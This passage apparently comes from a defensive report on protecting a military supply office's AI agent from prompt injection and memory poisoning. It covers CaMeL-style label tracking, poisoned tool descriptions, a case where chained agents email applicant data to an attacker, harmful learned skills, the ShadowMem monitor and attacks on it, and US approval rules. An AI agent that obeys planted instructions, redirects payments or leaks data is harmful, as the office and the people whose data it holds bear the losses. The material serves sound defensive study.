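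The loss has two causes, and the first is the fixed plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran CaMeL without any policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks. The share of completed tasks fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models evidently write better plans, but they can't plan for everything. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have to read updated documentation or switch to another service halfway through a task, and a plan that can't change in response to what the agent reads will then fail.

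The second cause is the policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. Some attacks got through without policy checks, but adding the checks roughly halved the share of tasks completed, to 37.5%. A stronger model won't recover this loss, because many of the tasks require the agent to do what the policy forbids, such as paying a bill according to the instructions in a file.

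Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking of secrets. Suppose a program sets a public flag to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips that line, and the flag keeps its public label even though its value now reveals that the balance is not low. CaMeL misses this because it updates labels only on the branch that runs. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL also trusts the initial prompt, a gap that matters more for memory.

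### Successors from 2026

PRUDENTIA, Kolluri and colleagues' system, gives the planning model the labels and policies that apply, so that it can avoid calls that would need approval. It builds on FIDES, in which the planner may read untrusted data but then needs a person's approval for consequential actions. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA cut approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES and completed up to 9% more tasks without human help. Fewer approvals would considerably help an office worried about tired approvers, even if the agent completed no more tasks overall.

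RANDORI, by Garby and colleagues, lets the plan endorse particular data. The researchers used the proof checker Lean to prove that its label tracking is sound. RANDORI completed roughly twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policy checks, and only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. In both failures, the user had asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, RANDORI would have blocked the payment, but it would also have refused the same task with the genuine file. Labels cannot make it safe to do whatever a document says. Garby and colleagues regard such tasks as a limit of the method and note that other systems fail on them too.

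Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, who include researchers at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, check the whole plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of all possible paths and searches it for violations. One of their rules forbids sending money if the recipient or the amount depends on untrusted data:

always (send money ⇒ neither recipient nor amount is tainted)

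The software can also enforce an order of events, such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. If a plan breaks a rule, the software sends the planner the offending path so that it can repair the plan. Because the software simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

Other systems relax the fixed plan. *Kaer* (2026) lets the planner revise it after a failure, but reports the failure through a fixed template so that no outside text reaches the planner. The planner does not revise the plan if a step reports success after reading only half the data. GAAP, the system in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026), completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as an undefended agent. It protects private data from disclosure but is not designed to keep a false account number out of a payment.

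### What happens when the agent saves a labelled value

All these systems can fail if the agent saves a value without its label. During Monday's session, the interpreter has a label showing that the account number came from an email. If the memory system stores only the text, next Monday's session loads an unlabelled note from the agent's own store. Some agents put such notes straight into the system prompt, which CaMeL treats as trusted. The privileged model then receives the attacker's words directly, so separating the two models gives no protection.

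Peters-Gill and colleagues showed the same failure between agents. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read a database that contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its message to a third agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request and also emailed the data to the attacker. Each agent had followed its own rules. A later session that loads an unlabelled note could likewise treat an instruction planted in it as the user's request.

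The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and preserves the labels. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

SPA applies the idea to memory. It splits each saved result into the value, its label and a short description, such as "invoice details from Monday's request". The planner receives only the description. To use the record, the planner adds a retrieval step to the plan, and the software restores the value with its original label. The software then checks every flow in the plan before it runs any tool.

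For the supply agent, which already has the false account 8846 for vendor 118 in an email, the difference looks like this:

| Step | Label lost at saving | Label stored with the record |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the email | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| The agent saves the account number | The record counts as the agent's own note | The record carries the label "untrusted" and names the email |
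| A later session loads the record | Trusted | Untrusted |
| The software combines it with the clerk's request | min(trusted, trusted) = trusted | min(trusted, untrusted) = untrusted |
| The software checks the order form | The payment goes through | The software blocks the payment |
| The agent saves the outcome | A second record now supports the false account | There is no successful payment to record |

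With the label, the office can fill in account 3301 on the order form from the vendor register, or require the clerk to confirm the number with the vendor. The accountant's question about the 200,000-dollar contract needs a further check, because the agent only displays an answer and a person makes the payment. Girrens and Wang treat the screen as another destination with its own policy, and their software blanks out any item that fails it. An office that also wants to read vendors' emails through the agent could apply this rule only to payment details.

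There is little evidence so far that SPA blocks delayed attacks. Girrens and Wang converted AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests with persistent data. Attacks succeeded in 0.2% of runs with label checks and 0.3% without them, so the test could hardly show a benefit. In two of the counted successes, the software had rejected the plan. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attack only weakly tests memory poisoning. The checks had a much clearer effect on task completion, which fell from 62.5% to 35.3%. They used a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, but most of the drop came from the strict rule, which rejected about 45% of the runs.

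The supply office takes its prices from vendors' emails, so a policy that demands trusted data for every argument would block every order. Girrens and Wang suggest setting a separate requirement for each argument. The account number would have to come from the register, while an emailed price could pass if it were within, say, 10% of the last invoice.

Giving a whole memory store one label would also be too crude. *AgentKernel* (2026) labels each memory item, so one vendor's email doesn't make the clerk's glove preference untrusted. Records that models derive from outside text are harder to label, because treating them all as untrusted could block much useful work, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out.

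*MemLineage* tries to reduce the loss with the influence weights stored in each record. It passes on the "untrusted" label only if every link in the chain is above a threshold. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link is 0.7 times as strong as the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, a false address loses the label once the agent has summarised it five times. For payments, the office should apply the strict rule and accept the extra questions.

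### Misleading tool descriptions

Labels and permissions rely on tools behaving as described. Many agents get tools from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other software. A connector sends the agent a list of its tools, with a name, a description and the expected arguments for each. The agent's software puts this list into the model's context, so whoever writes a description can influence the model before it calls any tool.

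The description of a price-comparison tool, for example, could present it as the required first step for every purchase. The agent might then send the tool each order, including details the supplier shouldn't see. If the agent saves this as its usual procedure, it can keep following it even after the connector is removed. CaMeL doesn't prevent this, because its privileged model reads the tool list before writing the plan.

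Girrens and Wang tested a way to hide tool descriptions from the model. The model states what kinds of tools the request needs without seeing which ones the office has installed, and software then looks for matches. On AgentDojo, about 75% of runs failed because the software found no suitable match, and without label checks the agent completed 14.1% of tasks instead of 53.0%. For now, an office will do better to review a short list of tools by hand.

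The reviewer should read each tool's description as if it were code, because it can change what the agent does. The description should state what the tool does and contain no instructions about other tools, memory or the order of work. The reviewer then runs the tool with harmless test data and compares its behaviour with the description. Each connector also needs its own login with the fewest possible permissions. For example, a tool that looks up prices does not need access to the mailbox.

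A tool can change after it has been reviewed. Pinning keeps such a change from going unnoticed by recording the approved version and a hash of its code, description and argument list. If the hash no longer matches, the software disables the tool until someone reviews it again. This works fully only for tools the office runs itself, because a supplier can alter a program on its own server without changing the description. The office should therefore host its own copy of any tool that handles payments or sensitive records.

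A sandbox, a closed environment for running a program, limits the damage from a bad tool that passes the review. In SPA, a tool can run in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system, an unprivileged account and a time limit. The tool exchanges only structured data with the rest of the agent, and the software checks that the data has the expected form. A tool that fetches prices needs a network connection, which the office can restrict to one address. The tool's output keeps its untrusted label because a correctly formatted account number can still be false.

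The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists sandboxing and least privilege among the controls available to organisations that deploy agents. The supply office therefore can't leave these controls entirely to the model's developer.

Skills need the same review and pinning. Neither a skill's text nor its scripts should give the agent extra permissions. If a restocking skill includes a step that emails the order history to a vendor, and the clerk's task doesn't include sending email, the software should block the call, however often the skill has worked before.

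## Detecting a poisoned memory and repairing the damage

Some attacks will get past all of these controls, and an office that doesn't look for them may learn of one only when the real vendor asks about its unpaid invoices. Staff then have to find the records that led to the wrong payments, remove them and everything the agent derived from them, and deal with the money and information that have already left the base.

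### What to log

A plain log of tool calls shows that the agent paid the account ending in 8846 on a certain Monday, but not why. In their tests, Gao and colleagues also logged the state of the store, the records that the agent retrieved for each request and the model's response. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, go further and have each step of a run store the identifiers of the memories, tool results and earlier claims it relied on. The software has to record these links while the agent works, because the method doesn't infer them from ordinary text logs afterwards. The repair misses contamination if a link is missing and discards good work if a link is false.

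For the supply agent, each log entry should contain:

- the request, the time and the user
- the number and version of every record the agent loaded
- the versions of the model, system prompt, skills and settings
- every tool call, with its arguments and result
- every record the agent saved, with the records and messages it came from

If the loaded records are missing from the log, an investigator can repeat the search to reconstruct them, as Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MemAudit*. But the store has changed since then, and newer records may displace the ones that mattered in the search results. The office therefore needs both the log and the versioned storage described earlier, and the agent must not be able to edit either.

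### Warning signs

The easiest alerts to set up are for payments. The ordering system can notify the head of the office whenever an account receives its first payment or a vendor's account differs from the one on the last order. Most of these alerts will have harmless causes, but a supply office changes vendors rarely enough that staff can check each alert by telephone.

A record that turns up in unrelated tasks is also worth checking, such as a note about a vendor's account retrieved for a question about loading dock hours. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied skills that agents learn from poisoned records of past tasks. One of their two test systems selected a harmful skill in 3 of 15 unrelated, harmless tasks. This sign doesn't help with an agent like Hermes, because its memory is always in context.

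Near-copies are harder to interpret because an attacker's repeated entries can look like the agent's own notes about successful orders. Software can count how many independent sources a group of similar records came from.

Scanning the text of stored records adds little. *memorywire* (2026) describes a test called PurgeBench, which plants 30 hostile entries in a store and scores the clean-up from 0 to 1:

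score = harmonic mean (share of poison removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to re-emergence

Doing nothing and wiping the memory store both score zero. OWASP's content detectors scored 0.036 because, like the filters described earlier, they miss plausible falsehoods.

### Shadow memory

Some attacks show only in a sequence of steps. An agent might find a confidential document, look up an outside contact and then email one to the other, and each step on its own is routine office work. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, built a safeguard for such cases called ShadowMem. It keeps a second memory, separate from the agent's own, that holds only what matters for security. Before each tool call, a small model updates this memory and then, in a second role, approves or rejects the call:

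m_t = M(m_{t−1}, s_{t−1})

decision = J(a_t given m_t)

Here m_t is the shadow memory at step t, s_{t−1} is the previous step and a_t is the agent's proposed action. M is the model acting as memory manager, and J is the same model acting as judge.

When users split a harmful task into innocent-looking calls, ShadowMem cut the attack success rate from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 17 of 18 harmless tasks (94.4%). When the attack came through repeated injections in outside content, its success rate fell to 0%, and the agent completed 73% of harmless tasks, about as many as without the defence. Attackers who knew the design and targeted both roles succeeded 12.5% of the time. The small model needed special training to achieve these results. Without that training, it stopped every attack in the first test, but only by rejecting every action.

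ShadowMem does not defend against memory poisoning, which Wang, Jiang and colleagues place outside its scope. The shadow memory starts out empty, so on the second Monday it would contain a routine request and an order that matches the agent's notes, but no trace of the previous week's email. An office could carry the shadow memory over between sessions, but the published results don't cover that.

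### Tracing by removal

Suppose the false address enters the store on a Monday, day 0, and the real vendor calls about an unpaid invoice on day 30. The log shows that the agent loaded four records for its latest order. To find out which of them mattered, Gao and colleagues run the task again without record i and measure how much the answer changes:

Δ_i = d(r, r_{−i})

r is the answer with all the records, r_{−i} is the answer without record i, and d is the difference between them. Since a model's answers vary, the office can run each version ten times on a dummy ordering system and take d as the change in the share of order forms that name account 8846. With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

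| Records removed | Forms with account 8846 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | – |
| 1: office prefers coated gloves | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 2: vendor 118 uses account 8846 | 9 of 10 | 0.1 |
| 3: last order to account 8846 went through | 8 of 10 | 0.2 |
| 4: loading dock closes at noon on Fridays | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 together | 0 of 10 | 1.0 |

Removed one at a time, records 2 and 3 look almost innocent, because each can stand in for the other. The formula for pairs brings this out:

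Ω_ij = Δ_i + Δ_j − d(r, r_{−ij}) = 0.1 + 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.7

When Ω is zero, the two effects add up. A negative value suggests that the records can replace each other, as here, and a positive value suggests that they need each other. If one note gave the account number and another said to use the newer account, removing either would stop the payment, and Ω would be 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Gao and colleagues designed the measure for records that need each other and found an average of 0.18 for attacks made of several pieces.

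For a record that acts only on a trigger, they compare its influence under two requests:

activation shift = Δ_i (trigger request) − Δ_i (ordinary request)

An investigator who reruns an order to test a suspect note has to use the original request and date. If the note redirects payments only in the last week of the financial year, it will not affect an order in March, so rerunning a March order will wrongly clear the note.

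When Gao and colleagues removed the planted records, 95.7% of the poisoned answers became clean for single records, 88.9% for combined pieces and 92.2% for records with a trigger. But they knew which records they had planted, and an investigator has to search. For n loaded records, testing every record and every pair takes

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2

versions of the task. Four records need 11 versions, or 110 reruns at ten each. Ten records need 56 versions, or 560 reruns, and a comparison with an ordinary request doubles that. A store of 400 records has 79,800 pairs, so without a log of what the agent loaded the method is hopeless. A cheaper first step is to remove all records from one source at a time.

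Tan and colleagues delete the record from the store and repeat the search, so a copy can take its place. Their version predicts whether a deletion would prevent the next wrong payment, while Gao and colleagues' version, which leaves the other loaded records as they were, explains the last one. Tan and colleagues also look for records that contradict similar ones, and rank each record by a weighted sum:

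suspicion = 0.6 × influence + 0.4 × contradiction

The test used memory stores in which 15% to 20% of the records came from the MINJA attack. With GPT-4o, deleting the top-ranked records cut the attack success rate from 70% to 0% for a question-answering agent and from 83.3% to 0% for a reasoning agent. Deleting the same number of records at random did not help. With a DeepSeek model, 10% of attacks on the question-answering agent still worked after the top-ranked records were deleted. The method becomes less effective as the share of poisoned records grows.

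### Why deleting the original record is not enough

Yang and colleagues' MemoryDojo tests showed that poison spreads from one record to others, and a learned skill is an especially durable copy. Ying and colleagues ran 25 tasks designed to trigger harmful skills. The agent selected a harmful skill in 10 of them before the researchers deleted the poisoned source records and in 8 afterwards, so 80% of the attacks survived the deletion. They tested only one model and counted an attack as successful if the agent selected a harmful skill. The agent did not carry out any real actions.

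Scanning the skills afterwards would have missed most of the poisoned ones. An LLM judge flagged 98.5% of the poisoned source records but only 11.4% of the skills the agent made from them. In a sample of 30 skills, the judge caught 10% when it saw the name and description and 37% when it saw only the content. Human reviewers would therefore do well to read a skill's content before its name and description.

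*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Graphiti and A-MEM. After a source record became invalid, 70% to 94% of the affected items were still available to the agent.

Deleting a record and its copies may not be enough, because the same information may have entered the store several times. *MemCut* (2026) found that a reader with access to the remaining records could still recover 85% to 99% of secret facts after the messages in which users disclosed them were deleted. Even in a system that keeps only raw messages, and so has no summaries to clean, about 60% could still be recovered after a wider clean-up. Similarly, if a fraudster mentions his account in three emails, there are three originals to find.

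### How completely agents repair their own memory

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether agents can repair a poisoned memory. Its 310 cases cover office work, daily life, and code and science. The researchers ran each case on 24 combinations of two agents (OpenClaw and Hermes), four memory systems and three models. In each case, the agent encounters hostile content during an ordinary task. If the agent saves the content, the researchers duplicate the poisoned memory store. They use one copy to test whether a later task causes harm. With the other, they ask the agent to clean up its memory without telling it which record is bad.

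The agents saved the hostile content in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack succeeded in 50.3%. When cleaning up, they removed or neutralised the poison in 86.3% of the poisoned stores, but kept all the required harmless records in only 62.5% and did both in 56.1%. Most commonly, when an agent failed, it deleted useful records along with the poison.

With A-MEM as the memory system and GPT-5.5 as the model, OpenClaw repaired 93% of poisoned stores, while Hermes repaired 24%. An office therefore can't judge a repair function by the memory product alone.

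An office that has already traced the bad record may do better than these figures, because it can give its agent, or preferably its administrator, much more precise instructions. The figures may also overstate success, because the testers judged the repair by the content of the store and did not run the harmful task again afterwards. Some of the stores that passed might still have led to a wrong payment. The testers also ran each case only once with each combination.

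### Restoring a snapshot or deleting by lineage

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, found a rollback function in only 27 of 435 works, and none that reported how well recovery worked after corruption or what resources it took. An office can recover in two basic ways. It can restore the whole memory store to a snapshot from before the attack, or it can trace the bad record's lineage and delete only that record and what came from it.

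Suppose the supply agent has saved 400 more records by day 30. Eight of them derive from the false address: five notes about orders, two session summaries and a restocking skill. The other 392 are harmless.

| | Restore the snapshot | Delete by lineage | Restore, then readmit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records taken out of use | 401 | 9 | 401 at first, 101 after an automatic check |
| Harmless records lost | 392 | None, if the lineage is right | 92, until staff have checked them |
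| Checking at two minutes a record | 13 hours, to save all 392 | 18 minutes | 3 hours |
| What can go wrong | The snapshot already contains poison | A missing link leaves a bad record in place | A faulty lineage lets a bad record back in |

Restoration is the safer method if the office knows when the attack began. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write. After a rollback, its answers and summaries matched the restored version about 10 percentage points better than those of the best method without snapshots. The snapshot has to include skills, instruction files and settings, or a change like the one in Cisco's MemoryTrap will survive the rollback. Restoring a snapshot can also bring back deleted data and withdrawn permissions. If the office withdrew a clerk's access on day 12, a snapshot from before day 0 still has the old permission. Lin and colleagues therefore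 require that current deletions and access rules apply to any restored store.

Deleting by lineage preserves the month's work but depends on the log being complete. If the log has an independent 95% chance of capturing each of the eight links, the chance that it captures all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%, so about one attempt in three would leave something behind.

Tests by Wang, Yu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their method follows the links from a known bad record, keeps whatever has independent support and reruns only the steps that the answer needs. In 150 cases it corrected the failed answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a repair directed by an LLM judge, and it kept every harmless record. But the fault came back in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the LLM judge's broader repair. Their support rule is also lenient, because one unaffected source is enough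 to save a plan, even if it confirms only the destination and not the budget. For a payment, the office should insist on a source for the account number itself.

How much a lineage deletion destroys depends on how much conversation each of the agent's summaries covers. Lin and colleagues report on LinEra, a system that counts everything the model could see as a source of what it wrote. Deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it summarised four turns at a time.

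The third column of the table combines the two methods. The office restores the snapshot, quarantines the later records and lets software readmit the 300 whose complete lineage leads back to clean sources. Staff check the 92 with gaps, and the nine known bad records stay out. Three hours of checking is reasonable for an agent that handles money. Zhao and colleagues' software similarly withdraws everything affected before it rebuilds anything. In one of their benchmarks, it could rebuild and validate 45% of the affected items after a correction and 22% after a deletion, so an office should expect to write some summaries and skills from scratch.

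### Steps outside the memory

Repairing the store does not recover the $25,000 that the agent sent to the fraudster on five Mondays. The office still has to take several other steps, roughly in this order.

1. Stop the agent from ordering and sending email, and let clerks place orders by hand. If other agents share the store, disconnect them too.
2. Preserve the evidence before anyone deletes a record. Staff copy the store, its snapshots, the logs, the skills and settings, and the original email with its full headers. They record a hash of each copy and keep the copies where no agent can load them.
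3. Tell the bank at once, since it may still be able to stop the latest transfer.
4. Revoke the agent's credentials and issue new ones. A fraudster who only sent an email may never have had a password, but the agent could have disclosed one. After an attack through an installed program, staff first remove the program or rebuild the computer, because it could steal the new credentials as well.
5. Review what the agent did since day 0, including what it told people. The accountant who asked for the vendor's address in week five may be about to send 200,000 dollars, and that payment appears nowhere in the agent's log of orders. Staff should search every conversation and outgoing message for the false account, and the base's payment system too.
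6. Tell the vendor, the accountant, any office that received information from the agent, and the security staff who handle fraud and intrusions.
7. Close the entry route. The email is still in the mailbox, and a freshly restored agent that finds it will save the address again.

Then the office tests the repaired agent on a dummy ordering system. One correct order is weak evidence of a repair, because the fault often returned in the tests by Wang, Yu and colleagues. The testers should run several weeks of simulated sessions with glove orders, the accountant's question and requests on dates that might set off a trigger, and inspect the store after each session. They can compare the results with those of a second copy of the agent whose store never received the email. Lin and colleagues describe a benchmark that pairs its tests in this way to separate the effects of the exposure from mistakes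 the agent would have made anyway. If the two copies behave alike, the office can restore the agent's permission to read, and later its permission to order, with a clerk checking each account number against the vendor register for the first few weeks.

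## Deciding whether the agent may be put into service

Before the supply agent places its first order, or returns to service after a repair, someone has to accept the remaining risk. In the US government, a senior official does this by granting authority to operate (ATO), which formally allows the system to be used. The official judges the system as it is on the day of the decision, but an agent with persistent memory may change in its next session.

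### How a system gets authority to operate

Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a study of the approval process, explains that federal law requires every agency to run an information security programme and that agencies comply by following NIST's Risk Management Framework. DoD (2022) sets out the Defense Department's version in Instruction 8510.01. The framework has seven steps:

1. Prepare. The organisation sets its own rules, and the programme finds an official with the power to approve its system.
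2. Categorise. Staff rate the sensitivity of the information the system will handle.
3. Select controls. NIST's catalogue has more than 1,000 security controls, and most military systems need several hundred.
4. Implement the controls and document them.
5. Assess. Assessors, who may be outside contractors, check whether the controls work.
6. Authorise. The official accepts the remaining risk, sets conditions or refuses. A contractor can't take this decision.
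7. Monitor the system while it is in use.

An ATO covers a combination of people, processes and technology for one mission. If the motor pool wants the same agent, it needs its own ATO, although its official may reuse the supply office's evidence.

DoD (2025) has added a *Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* for AI. The infrastructure that hosts a model needs an authorization to operate (ATO), but the model itself does not. Staff assess the model separately and put the results in the system's file. Adding a model to an approved system typically needs no new ATO, but the authorizing official makes the final decision, and a change in the level of risk should lead to a new one. The guide sets no general standard for sufficient evidence, so each team has to agree with its official on what to prove.

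### Approving an agent that keeps changing

The guide's examples of change during use are updated training data, new models and new technical approaches, but not notes that the agent saves to its memory. DoD also tells teams to decide when a model stops learning, because that choice affects how attackers can reach it. But an agent with persistent memory keeps learning after the developer has frozen the model.

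The sensitivity rating can go out of date too. One delivery note about gloves is harmless, but a year of them might show when a unit prepares to move. DoD recommends checking, at least at every reauthorisation, whether a system's information needs a higher rating. The office should check more often for an agent that saves records every week.

DoD's proposed remedy for one-off approvals is the continuous ATO, which stays valid as long as a system meets certain conditions, including active cyber defence and constant monitoring. As of July 2025, DoD had not yet defined the criteria for AI systems. Monitoring would help with stolen passwords and altered files, but it might not catch the vendor's email or the order that follows it, because both look like ordinary business.

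A better answer is to approve limits on what the memory can become. In the notation used earlier, M_t is the content of the store after session t, and U is everything the memory system does when it saves. Let A be the set of store contents that the official has accepted. The approval stays valid if

M_0 is in A, and U(M, s) is in A for every M in A and every session s

because every later M_t is then in A as well. Under the save policy proposed for the supply agent, A is easy to describe. It contains any product in the catalogue, any dock hours, any valid cost code and any delivery time within a set range. Ordinary code rejects everything else, and testers can try the extremes. A value in A can still be false, so the official has to accept the harm that a false one could do, such as a lorry arriving at a closed dock. If the agent saves free text, nobody can describe A well enough to approve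 it.

### Security rules with more force than the principles

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the National Defense Authorization Act of 18 December 2025, gave the secretary of defense 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address prompt injection, data leakage, model tampering and several other threats. Memory poisoning is not on the list, but the section also requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", and a record planted in an agent's memory fits that description.

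The deadline for the policy was 16 June 2026. There is no known public announcement of it, but the policy may still exist, since the section doesn't require the department to publish it. A report to Congress on the department's AI security practices was due by 31 August. An official who wants to rely on the policy should ask the department's chief information officer for a copy.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, continuous monitoring and incident reporting, and the secretary must make contractors follow it, for instance by amending the procurement rules. Covered technology includes all components involved in developing and deploying a system. A memory store could qualify, but the examples given are source code, model weights and development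 data, so an office should name the store in its contract.

The section also requires the secretary to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development. The framework is meant to build on existing schemes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which checks contractors' security. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of that scheme on 13 July and began a review to reduce the burden on companies, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an August 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner.

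Section 1533 sets up a team to write a standard assessment framework for AI models. The framework must cover performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and ethical principles (WilmerHale, *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*, 2025). It isn't due until June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A supply office's own agent has far fewer users, so it doesn't count as major, however much money it can spend.

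The act for fiscal 2027 may also add provisions on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and on using AI agents "at scale and speed". Basumallik and colleagues found such provisions in the House and Senate drafts. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. Provisions can change or disappear in negotiation, so an office should check the enacted version before citing them.

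The Defense Department's testing manual, DoDM 5000.101, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data, as quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026). For an agent with memory, the equivalent is a set of attacks that the supplier has never seen, since a supplier could otherwise tune its filter to them. Courtney also describes the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by test results, that a system is trustworthy enough for a particular use. The services don't share a standard for how strong that evidence must be, so the Navy need not accept a result that satisfied the Air Force.

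A Pentagon instruction on software has been in force since 8 September 2026. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the instruction treats code written by AI as "unverified input" and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical functions. Teams must also record which models and versions they used and include the list in the software's evidence file. The instruction covers software development, but an agent that writes scripts into its own skills also produces code, so an official could reasonably apply the same rule to those scripts.

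NIST is working on more specific help in the form of overlays, which are selections from its control catalogue, each adapted to one kind of system. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists five proposed overlays, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. In October 2026 NIST renamed the project, but the page showed no draft of either agent overlay, and its only draft material was an outline for predictive AI. For now, an office has to choose the controls for its agent's memory itself. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report* offers guidance on securing AI-enabled systems under the same framework.

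An American office could also copy into its contract a duty from JSP 936, the British directive of 2024, to report every remaining vulnerability, because an official can accept only risks that have been disclosed.

### The Five Eyes advice

On 1 May 2026, cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It sorts the risks into five kinds:

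- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs, or from someone stealing its identity.
- Design and configuration risks include permissions that the software checks only once, at start-up.
- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a harmful way or an attacker manipulates it.
- Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside components, through which one failure can spread.
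- Accountability risks arise when nobody can reconstruct why an agent acted or who is responsible.

The example of privilege risks resembles the supply office. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only once. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's name.

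The agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity, registering it, and replacing long-lived passwords with ones that expire when the job is done. These measures make the supply agent harder to impersonate, but they would not expose the false payment address, because the genuine agent sends that payment.

The document says little about memory for its length. The agencies describe memory as part of the attack surface, since agents load its contents into the context, and they want staff to monitor how agents use it. They also say agents should consider how trustworthy a source is. They never mention memory poisoning by name, and they discuss data poisoning only for training data. They advise rolling an agent back to "known-good" behaviour, which for the supply agent means restoring its memory store as well as its software.

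The most restrictive advice, in the introduction, is that organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give an agent broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The agencies want organisations to start with such tasks and give agents more autonomy in stages.

### Caution against speed

The Pentagon is moving faster than that. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) reports that an Army task force has "mapped out" an entire cyber protection team made up of agents. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI helps manage classified and other sensitive material. If the trial uses agents, it goes directly against the joint advice, which the NSA, part of the Defense Department, helped write.

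There are good reasons to want faster approval. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while critical fixes waited for approval. That is one person's judgement, but the incentives she describes make such delays likely, because officials are held accountable for security breaches but not for the consequences of a late system. A security firm's survey of 20 projects found that approvals took up to 36 months. Courtney puts the usual time at three to six months, which makes the January strategy's 30-day deadline for new models impossible to meet. Carroll also says that much of the delay adds little security, because assessors seldom know the software, the threats and the mission equally well.

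Caution is warranted because no one can yet prove much about an agent. The joint guidance describes current evaluation methods as sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly realistic, with gaps that make reliable validation "nearly impossible". The staff to fill those gaps are scarce. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found workforce problems in the department's responsible AI programme. Officials told GAO that the department had 378 reported AI uses in February 2026. One reported use can cover many agents, but officials can hardly have examined each of the roughly 100,000 agents that staff had built on GenAI.mil by April.

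Congress has not settled the argument. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the Pentagon may apply the assessment framework less cautiously than the law's wording suggests, but there is agreement on cybersecurity because Hegseth's own definition of responsible AI includes secure use. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports that senators from both parties proposed new reporting rules for large AI contractors in October 2026.

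For the supply agent, the two sides can largely be reconciled. It originally could pay strangers and hand out account numbers, so it was not low-risk even though it only bought gloves. With four typed fields and an ordering tool that takes payment addresses from the vendor register, it comes close to the agencies' description, and an official has much less to examine. Reducing what an agent can do is often the quickest way to get it approved. This doesn't work for a cyber defence agent that needs wide access to be useful, so the official has to accept either a real delay or a risk that nobody can measure well.

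### An acceptance record for the supply agent

The record below lists what the office must prove before its agent starts work. The thresholds are proposals for this invented office and do not come from any official text.

| Requirement | Evidence | Threshold and reason | Repeat after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The office knows every store and write route | File comparisons from sessions with a harmless marker in each source | No marker in a store that is missing from the map, because an unknown store has no controls | A new tool, memory source or software version |
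| Outside text stays out of memory | Copies of the store after attacks that the supplier has never seen | No hostile content after 300 varied attacks, which puts the write rate below about 1% | A new model, tool or memory source |
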